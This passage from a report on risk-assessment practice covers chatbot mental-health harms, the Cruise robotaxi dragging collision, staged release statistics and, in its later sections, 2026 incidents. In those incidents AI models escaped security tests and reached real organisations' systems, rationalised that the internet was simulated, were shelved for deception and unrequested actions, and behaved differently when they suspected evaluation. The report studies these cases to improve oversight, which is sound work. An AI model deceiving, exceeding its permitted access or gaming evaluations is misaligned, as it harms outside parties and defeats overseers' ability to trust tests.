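A third kind of study examines chatbots' answers to simulated users. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The simulated users showed suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make them realistic, Transluce drew on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek support from ChatGPT and Claude.

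Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but some still had trouble with less clear cases, such as requests for fiction or role-play about suicide. The study is good evidence about P1 and, unlike a developer's own tests, allows comparisons between companies. It cannot show what a person would have done after reading the answers.

### Lawsuits over users' deaths

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Seven more suits followed in California in November, four of them over suicides. None had come to trial by the end of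 the year.

The claims are unproven, and the April update cannot explain the boy's death, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released it. If his parents are right, GPT-4o was already dangerous for some users before the update. That would weaken the case for the release condition suggested above, because a new model could be no more sycophantic than the old one and still be unsafe.

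Lawsuits can uncover evidence that surveys and simulations lack, such as one person's complete conversations with a chatbot over months. They are less useful for estimating how common a harm is, because families sue after a death, while someone who called a crisis line at a chatbot's urging has no reason to go to court. An assessor can use a credible complaint to add a harm to the list and describe how it might happen, without treating the complaint as proof or estimating the harm's frequency from the number of suits.

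### What developers test now

OpenAI took months to add the missing entries. In late August 2025, four months after the update, its *Helping people when they need it most* still listed sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies as areas the company was working to improve. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month. In October it announced that its standard safety tests for future models would cover emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies as well as suicide and self-harm.

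The first results suggest what the delay had cost. OpenAI scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area:

| Area | In the standard tests before October 2025? | August version: acceptable responses | October version: acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | No | 27% | 92% |

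The August version did worst in the two areas that OpenAI had not included in its standard tests. This fits the idea that developers fix what they measure, but does not prove it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases where its existing models did badly, so the low starting scores partly reflect the choice of questions. The large gains should also be read with caution, because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its progress.

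Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 responses. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o. This is smaller than the improvement in the automated scores, though that comparison used a different model. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the judgements, which is moderate at best, since chance alone could produce about 50% agreement.

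A developer that adds a test must still decide how bad a result has to be to stop a release. In the system card for GPT-5.1, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI disclosed that one version did slightly worse on mental health than its October predecessor, though better than the August version. Releasing it may have been reasonable given the small decline, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell how large a decline would have blocked the launch.

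The tests have since become broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognise it from the whole exchange. Such conversations are closer to how people behave than a single alarming question. For users under 18, the company also tests subjects including emotional reliance and eating disorders, and reports improvement in all of them over the previous model. It warns that these scores come from deliberately hard cases and do not estimate how often failures occur in normal use.

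OpenAI has also developed a public test, MentalHealthBench, with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers emergencies as well as everyday stress and difficult relationships, where the April update could do harm without anyone mentioning suicide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report on two smaller models, includes this test and another in which simulated users try to draw the model into harmful answers.

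Other developers have moved in the same direction. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model was less sycophantic and less likely to encourage delusions than its predecessors. But each company chooses its own test questions and passing score, so their results are hard to compare without outside studies such as Transluce's.

Concern about psychological harm has also helped stop a product. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI indefinitely halted an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in March 2026. The newspaper's sources said staff and investors worried about minors, unhealthy emotional dependence and the company's mission. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of intimate conversations because hard data were lacking. In April 2025 it had launched the GPT-4o update despite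 a similar gap in its evidence. However, the adult mode was a more obvious danger to the company's reputation, so comparing the two decisions does not show how much better assessment mattered.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest test so far of OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour came in September 2026. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release over safety concerns.

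OpenAI confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. These were failures of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as its developers intended. Neither report mentions psychological harm to users.

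The case is still relevant to the April update because deception was among the behaviours that OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat as grounds for blocking a launch. Before then, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. This time OpenAI gave a bad result on behaviour more weight than the expected gains in performance, and withdrew a flagship model shortly before its release.

One cancelled release cannot show how the company would treat a model that is honest, capable and popular but agrees with users slightly too readily. Deception and unauthorised actions alarm a developer's engineers and business customers, whereas many users enjoy flattery. OpenAI presented the next flagship model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026.

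## Physical harm: the Cruise robotaxi collision of October 2023

Chatbot developers choose their own tests and passing scores, but car makers share an international standard, ISO 26262, that uses ratings of a hazard to determine how much safety work is required. A collision involving Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, shows how much those ratings can miss. In October 2023, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

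### How car engineers rate a hazard

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a fault together with a driving situation, because the same fault can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road at night. For each combination, the engineers rate three factors:

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
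|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | High | – |

In this standard, exposure means how often a car is in the situation, regardless of how often the fault occurs. Controllability is the chance that the driver or another person involved can act in time to prevent the injury.

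The standard then uses a table to assign a safety level from A, the least demanding, to D. The combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives level D, and each step down on any factor lowers the level by one. If the result falls below A, or any factor is rated 0, ordinary quality management is enough. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is typically a level D hazard, while a tail light failure is typically level A. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), a guide from the automotive engineering society SAE, gives a method and example ratings for hazards that lead to collisions.

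The table in effect adds up ordered ratings, which is usually hard to justify but is partly justified here. E2, E3 and E4 can stand for less than 1%, 1% to 10% and more than 10% of driving time, so each step is roughly tenfold, as is the step from C1 to C2. Adding ratings on a tenfold scale amounts to multiplying the probabilities behind them. This justification does not extend to the severity ratings, because their steps have no such basis.

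Now take a car that pulls over after a collision with a person beneath it. The person could die (S3) and can do almost nothing to prevent it (C3), so the level depends entirely on exposure:

| Exposure | How often a typical driver is in this situation | Safety level with S3 and C3 |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Practically never | None |
| E1 | Less than once a year | A |
| E2 | A few times a year | B |
| E3 | Once a month or more | C |
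| E4 | On almost every drive | D |

Most drivers never have a person beneath their car, so an engineer would probably choose E1 or even E0. At level A, the team can check its design in an informal walkthrough. Higher levels call for formal inspections, and levels C and D also call for validation by simulation or with a prototype. If the engineer chooses E0, the standard requires no special safety work, even though the hazard can kill. This rating is a reconstruction, not Cruise's own, but it shows how a guess about how rarely a situation occurs can determine how thoroughly a team looks for faults.

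### Why the standard fits a driverless car imperfectly

In automated cars, controllability is an estimate of whether a driver or passenger can override the system and avoid injury, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. This assumes that somebody is in a position to take over, but the Cruise car had nobody on board. If engineers rate almost every hazard C3 because the car is empty, controllability no longer helps them tell hazards apart.

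ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) applied it to lane-centering systems, it left out cases in which working sensors and software misread the road, for example in poor light, and said these needed a separate analysis. An analysis at Cruise that used only ISO 26262 would have had the same gap. Investigators there found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision.

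ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this gap. It covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. Engineers look for "functional insufficiencies", such as a sensor with a blind spot, and for the conditions that make them dangerous. They also consider foreseeable misuse. The developer sets a criterion for acceptable risk, since the standard has no levels from A to D, and decides how much testing would show that the car meets it.

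Even a team that uses both standards has to choose which situations to examine. Autonomous Vehicle International describes dividing a car's operating area into typical stretches of road and checking each one against as many as 36 pre-crash scenarios. This is a sensible way to find causes of collisions, but the Cruise software made its worst decision after a collision, so a team that used only pre-crash scenarios could have missed it.

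### The collision

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned in a filing with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that the technical report is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent safety analysis, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

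At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan crossed an intersection side by side. A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
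| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.25 seconds before | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts to pull over, with her beneath it |
| 8.8 seconds after | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if the software had ordered it to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact. Yet Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These statements are hard to reconcile, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that last chance to brake. The software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would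 cross the robotaxi's own path.

Koopman adds that the robotaxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

A human driver would probably have hit her too, which excuses much of the first injury. By Exponent's figures, people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and the car then needed at least another 1.1 seconds to stop. But Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened, so the comparison with human drivers does not excuse the dragging.

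### How a safety manoeuvre became the hazard

Cruise's software made a small risk assessment after every collision. It estimated how likely the impact was to have injured someone, based partly on the type of object and where it hit the car, and then chose a response. In this case, a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side collision, which it treated as less severe, and ordered the car to pull over.

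It made this mistake because it inferred the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the pedestrian was so low and so close to the car that the laser sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg. Better recognition of people would not have changed the response, because the software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map misplaced that lane's edge.

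The person beneath the car caused its wheels to turn at different speeds, which triggered a software check for mechanical faults that stopped the car. Without that check, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is normally a safety measure, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had already faced public criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets. California requires driverless cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" when their automation fails. Koopman points out that this term means only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, which need not be the safest choice.

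NHTSA's study, like ISO 14971, calls for a further analysis to check that safety measures create no new hazards. For the pullover, that analysis could have started with the question of what might be under or beside the car when it begins to move. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through a crash like this one "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but an assessor could have listed the danger without predicting this particular sequence. A cyclist who falls in front of the car or a drunk person lying in the road could also end up beneath it.

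The car could also have waited briefly before moving. Remote operators connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that it should have stayed where it was until they confirmed that it could move. Suppose that 1 in 100 collisions with something other than a vehicle leaves a person beneath the car, and that other vehicles hit 1 in 10,000 cars that wait in their lane for 30 seconds. Moving at once would then put someone in danger 100 times as often as waiting. Both figures are invented, but either could be wrong by a factor of ten and waiting would still be safer.

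In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose as a general rule that people should take part in medium- and high-risk decisions but may merely supervise low-risk ones. They acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delays in an emergency. In the Cruise collision, however, the car had already stopped, so a delay of a few seconds would have prevented harm.

Cruise's remedy was a software update that, it stated, would have kept the car where it was. This change needs the same scrutiny, because cars that stay put more often will also block more lanes. Braking can also have side effects. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes software that could make the car brake unexpectedly, sometimes for a danger it had wrongly detected, and so increase the risk that a vehicle following closely would hit it from behind. The recall covered 1,194 vehicles, according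 to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024).

### Once in 10 million to 100 million miles

The day after the collision, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the collision an extremely rare "edge case".

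Cruise did not quantify the risk until after the collision. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a three-week review of past driving data and extensive simulations, from which the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise reached this estimate on 26 October and paused its driverless fleet the same day, two days after California suspended its permit.

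Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the collision. That includes two years of driverless service, so the total was lower when Cruise first carried passengers without a driver. If the true rate of such an event was one in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles was 39%. If the rate was one in 100 million miles, the chance was 5%. Test driving before release would therefore probably not have revealed the problem, but simulation could have. The recall covered software dating back to October 2021, so the flaw may have been on the road for almost two years.

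The estimate also shows why exposure ratings designed for individual drivers work badly for a fleet. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a single car would have such a collision once in 200 to 2,000 years, which would count as very rare. But the recall covered 950 cars, all running software with the same flaw and all the responsibility of one company. At the same mileage per car, the fleet would drive 47.5 million miles a year and have between one such collision every two years and almost five a year.

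The word "rare" also has to be judged against a baseline. In the United States, there is about one road death, from any cause, for every 80 million miles driven. At Cruise's estimated rate, this flaw alone would have put someone at risk of serious injury about as often as road deaths occur, or up to eight times as often.

Cruise's software had another rare flaw besides the pullover. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, which Cruise filed earlier in 2023, describes software that in "rare circumstances" could misjudge the movement of articulated vehicles. If a car has 50 separate flaws that each cause a collision once in 50 million miles, together they will cause one every million miles on average. A team that dismisses each flaw as an edge case may overlook this combined risk.

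Vogt had some reason to keep the fleet running. Cruise's later estimate implies a 1% to 10% chance of another such collision if the cars drove a million miles over the next three weeks. But nobody at the company knew this on 3 October. The overall safety record was also the wrong evidence, because in almost all of those miles the cars never had to respond to a person underneath.

### Methods with a different third factor

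Some methods replace controllability with detectability, which is how likely the maker's checks are to find a problem before it harms anyone. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), common in manufacturing, engineers rate severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. The radiotherapy specialists who multiply three ratings use this type of method. Khlaaf warns against relying on FMEA for AI because it examines defects in individual components, whereas AI systems often fail because of how the whole system behaves. In the Cruise car, for example, each component did what its designers intended.

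AI developers use similar scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a developer's framework that scores hazards from 1 to 64. Multiplying three ratings from 1 to 4 gives the same range. A scale built this way is coarser than it looks, because the 64 possible combinations produce only 16 different scores.

A detectability rating can still add useful information. Suppose a team rates the dragging hazard 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood, and rates scraping a kerb 1 for severity and 4 for likelihood. Multiplying the two ratings gives both hazards a score of 4. If the team then adds a detection rating of 4 for the dragging, because ordinary test drives would rarely reveal it, and 1 for the scrape, the scores become 16 and 4, and the hazard that most needs a special search ranks first.

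The weakness is that the people who rate detectability are usually the ones whose tests may have missed the problem. If Cruise's engineers had trusted their simulations and rated the dragging hazard 1 for detection, it would have scored 4 again, the same as the scraped kerb, and the score would not have shown that their confidence was misplaced. A safer rule would be to examine every hazard with the highest severity rating, whatever its other two ratings, and to use the product only to rank the rest.

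Many developers have not defined what they would do with a score. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The grades measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company may do better or worse in practice. ISO 26262 is stronger on what to do with a score, because a level C rating requires engineers to do specific work.

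### Cruise's closure and Waymo's recalls

Cruise's staff also underrated the severity of the collision that night. The response team first classed it as "Sev-1", a minor collision, based on information from the remote operators, and took two hours to raise it to the top level. One of those operators had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet, and a contractor at the scene had found blood two to three car lengths behind the car, but the people choosing the rating did not receive this information. Cruise failed to tell California's motor vehicle department about the dragging at a briefing the next day, which contributed to the suspension of its permit.

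NHTSA opened an investigation two weeks after the collision. It had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors in May 2024, but General Motors announced in December that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

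Waymo, Cruise's main rival, judges each software release against several acceptance criteria instead of a single risk score. These criteria include predicted collision risk, obedience to traffic rules, and tests of whether the software avoids collisions at least as well as a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. That is a demanding standard for avoiding collisions, but a car could meet it in every test and, after a collision, still move off with someone beneath it. The Cruise case therefore suggests adding a separate criterion for what the car does after an impact.

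A recall of driverless cars is often the public record of a repair that is already complete. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software could let them hit gates and chains, but it had installed a correction months earlier. Cruise had also fixed a software problem involving articulated vehicles before it issued a recall.

That record does not prove that the repair worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars kept passing its stopped buses after software updates, and in January 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Passing a stopped bus is far more common than trapping a pedestrian, so the district could count violations and see that the updates had not fixed the problem. No one could check a fix for the dragging hazard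 that way, because a fleet might drive tens of millions of miles before it happened again.

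## Harms that nobody listed

An assessment can leave out a harm that somebody could easily have named. The rule that made Dutch parents repay a whole year's benefit was in force before the benefits model existed, and OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Other harms surprise everyone and need different remedies, so it helps to ask who, if anyone, knew about a risk.

### Known, overlooked and unimagined risks

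Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. If they are aware of a risk and understand it, they can measure it. The other combinations need different work. The examples here come from other cases:

| Situation | Name | Example | Recommended methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know of the risk but understand it poorly | Known unknown | Emotional dependence that grows over months | Modelling scenarios and future threats |
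| Somebody knows of the risk, or could work it out, but the assessment omits it | Unknown known | The Dutch repayment rule | Rigorous testing, critical review of assumptions, monitoring after release |
| Nobody has conceived of the risk | Unknown unknown | Damage to the ozone layer from refrigerants | Exploring ways to fail, repeated assessment, a safety margin |

True examples of the last kind are rare, but chlorofluorocarbons are one. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic and flammable refrigerants. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

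After an accident, a company has a motive to claim that no one had imagined the harm, since that would excuse it for missing the problem. An investigator should first check whether an engineer, a lawyer or a customer had already raised it.

### The security tests of 2026

In 2026, several organisations found that AI models had entered real computer systems during security tests. These tests measure how well a model can break into a network, usually a simulated one belonging to an invented company. Developers run them before release to decide which safeguards a model needs.

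On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

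Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests had left the connection open, and neither side knew. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability. Anthropic acknowledges that running models without these safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained.

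The assessment of danger to outsiders therefore depended entirely on the assumption that the test had no connection to the outside world. A model in an isolated test cannot damage a stranger's computer, so nobody needs to estimate how often it would try. Once a connection is open, the risk depends on how often the model tries, which nobody estimated.

Other organisations relied on different assumptions. OpenAI had isolated its models, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In August, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped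 tests (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026).

Anthropic first blamed its four incidents mainly on operations, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. After closer study, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned as well, since they tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and pursued the task recklessly. The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

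People could have identified this risk with knowledge they already had. Any network engineer knows that someone can misconfigure a test machine, and Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within its bounds.

### Writing down assumptions

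Every low rating depends on things the assessor takes for granted. A team cannot write them all down, but it can ask which statement, if false, would turn a low rating into a high one. For the security tests, the entry might have been:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The test machines cannot reach the internet |
| If it is false | A model without safeguards may attack real systems |
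| Check | Try to reach an outside website from every machine before each test |
| Person responsible | A named engineer at the developer, even if a partner built the test |

The last line matters because two organisations shared the work. Anthropic's list of measures that could have exposed the problem includes checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests live.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case that misaligned models pose little danger into numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A reviewer can challenge that claim directly, whereas most assessments leave readers to assume the list of dangers is complete. The report also names ways its conclusions could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

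The evidence for writing down assumptions comes from accidents, not experiments, and the practice works only if somebody checks the assumptions. If Anthropic's staff had copied "The test is isolated" from the partner's description onto their form, it would have looked reassuring even though nobody had checked it.

### Searching other people's incidents

The 2026 tests are unusually clear evidence that reading about other people's accidents helps. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had found three incidents by the following day. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing, so the incidents might have stayed hidden without the search.

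Anthropic succeeded because it looked for any case in which a model had reached the internet from a test, whatever the cause. OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier, while Anthropic's had used an open connection. A team that had checked only for the software flaw in OpenAI's case could have found that it didn't have it and stopped looking.

Before a release, an assessor can do the same with the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC repository. Searching by type of product will find the obvious precedents. Searching by outcome, such as "lost benefits" or "acted without permission", may find cases from other industries with the same chain of events. A tool such as RiskLens can make the first selection.

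Finding no match in an incident database is much weaker evidence than finding one. These databases depend heavily on news reports, so they include few harms that victims never noticed or companies kept private. They also cannot include failures that have not happened yet. An assessor should therefore use them to add harms to the list and never to remove any.

### Imagining that the release has failed

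People can also search for harms by holding a "premortem", in which team members imagine that their project has failed and write down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein described the exercise in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007).

The best-known evidence for the premortem, in which a team assumes that a project has failed and explains why, is *Back to the Future* (1989). Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, and separately varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. The premortem therefore seems to be useful because it presents failure as certain, whereas "What might go wrong?" presents it as only possible.

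The experiments in this work examined how many reasons people gave and what kind, but not whether the reasons turned out to be correct. Klein therefore overstates the result when he cites the work as showing that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had people assess a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or using other methods did. Lower confidence helps when a team is too sure of itself, but it does not show that the team found the right dangers.

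The exercise takes so little effort that this evidence is enough to justify using it. A team might start from the statement "It is March, and we have withdrawn the assistant because it hurt people who had never used it", and have everyone write an explanation before discussing it. Changing the victims in the statement should help, since wording strongly influences which harms people name. For a security test, "We have damaged a company that has nothing to do with this test" quickly leads people to ask how the model got out, although that is easier to see now than it was in January 2026.

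### Open-ended testing by outsiders

Outsiders are useful because they don't share the developer's assumptions. San José's residents showed this when they asked what the city would do with its pictures of tents. Outsiders keep that advantage only if they can choose what they examine. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lets METR read records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees give it confidential information.

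Outside tests can reveal a danger but cannot prove that none remains. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that failing to make a system do something does not show that it can't, and that testers usually draw out less than the system's full ability. AISI tested whether two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research of their own accord. Neither tried to, but AISI warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested.

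Outsiders also bring new risks. One partner built all the tests involved in Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards against cyberattacks.

### What a trial without incidents proves

Staged release provides evidence that no list can supply. Suppose a product seriously harms someone once in 10,000 uses. If a company opens it to everyone and people use it a million times on the first day, it harms about 100 people before anyone can react. If the company instead allows 1,000 uses, then another 10,000, it can expect about one harm in total and has a 67% chance of seeing at least one before it widens access further.

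It also has a 33% chance of seeing none. A clean trial limits how high the true rate can plausibly be, but does not show that it is zero. If p is the chance of harm in each use, the chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

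p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 uses without an incident, the upper bound on the rate of incidents is 3 in 10,000. If people use the product a million times a month, the clean trial is still compatible with up to 300 incidents a month.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each use carries the same chance of harm, independently of the others.
- The people and tasks in the trial resemble those after release.
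- Any harm appears during the trial, and somebody reports it.
- The product stays the same.

If 100 people account for all 10,000 uses, and harm depends mainly on who the person is, the trial contains closer to 100 independent observations, and the bound is about 3% rather than 0.03%. The bound also rises, from 3/n to 30/n, if the company learns of only one harm in ten.

A trial cannot detect harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts. If dependence on a companion chatbot takes six months to become serious, a four-week trial will record no cases, however common it is. Nobody has been observed for long enough, so the formula gives no bound. Chlorofluorocarbons would have passed any trial of ordinary length, because a leaking refrigerator did not visibly hurt the household that owned it.

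Trials can also miss harms to rare groups of users. Suppose that 1 person in 2,000 is especially vulnerable and that the product harms a tenth of such people. A trial with 1,000 people has a 61% chance of including none of them and only about a 5% chance of recording a harm. After release to 10 million people, the product would harm about 500. Even if the trial included one vulnerable person who was unharmed, that result would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a risk above 95% for this group.

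A low average can also hide a high risk under a rare condition, and a company that releases its product into new surroundings may make that condition common. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of those records at random would have had a 64% chance of missing all six. In AISI's test, where the internet was available in every run, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of them. The tests and models differed, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

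A company can partly close these gaps by following some early users for months and by using simulations to study people it would be wrong to expose to the risk. It also has to measure harm during the trial. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update mainly recorded whether people liked the answers, so more participants would not have helped much.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing an AI model poses a difficulty that testing a refrigerator does not, because the model may detect that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

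A model can think about being tested without changing its behaviour. In its audits, Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company said little about whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

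Safety tests can make a model look either better or worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Giving the right purpose and giving a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

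In Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and this false belief was part of the danger. When Anthropic tried to recreate the situation safely, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Since they were right, the result doesn't show what they would do outside a simulation.

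All this undermines the assumption that trial uses resemble later ones. If a model behaves differently whenever it suspects it is being tested, the 3/n bound applies only to its behaviour when it is suspicious, and running more trials does not fix this. Developers can make tests more realistic and compare the results with ordinary use, as OpenAI is starting to do. That comparison requires some people to be using the model already, which is another reason to begin with a small release.

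### Rules for stopping and actions that can be undone

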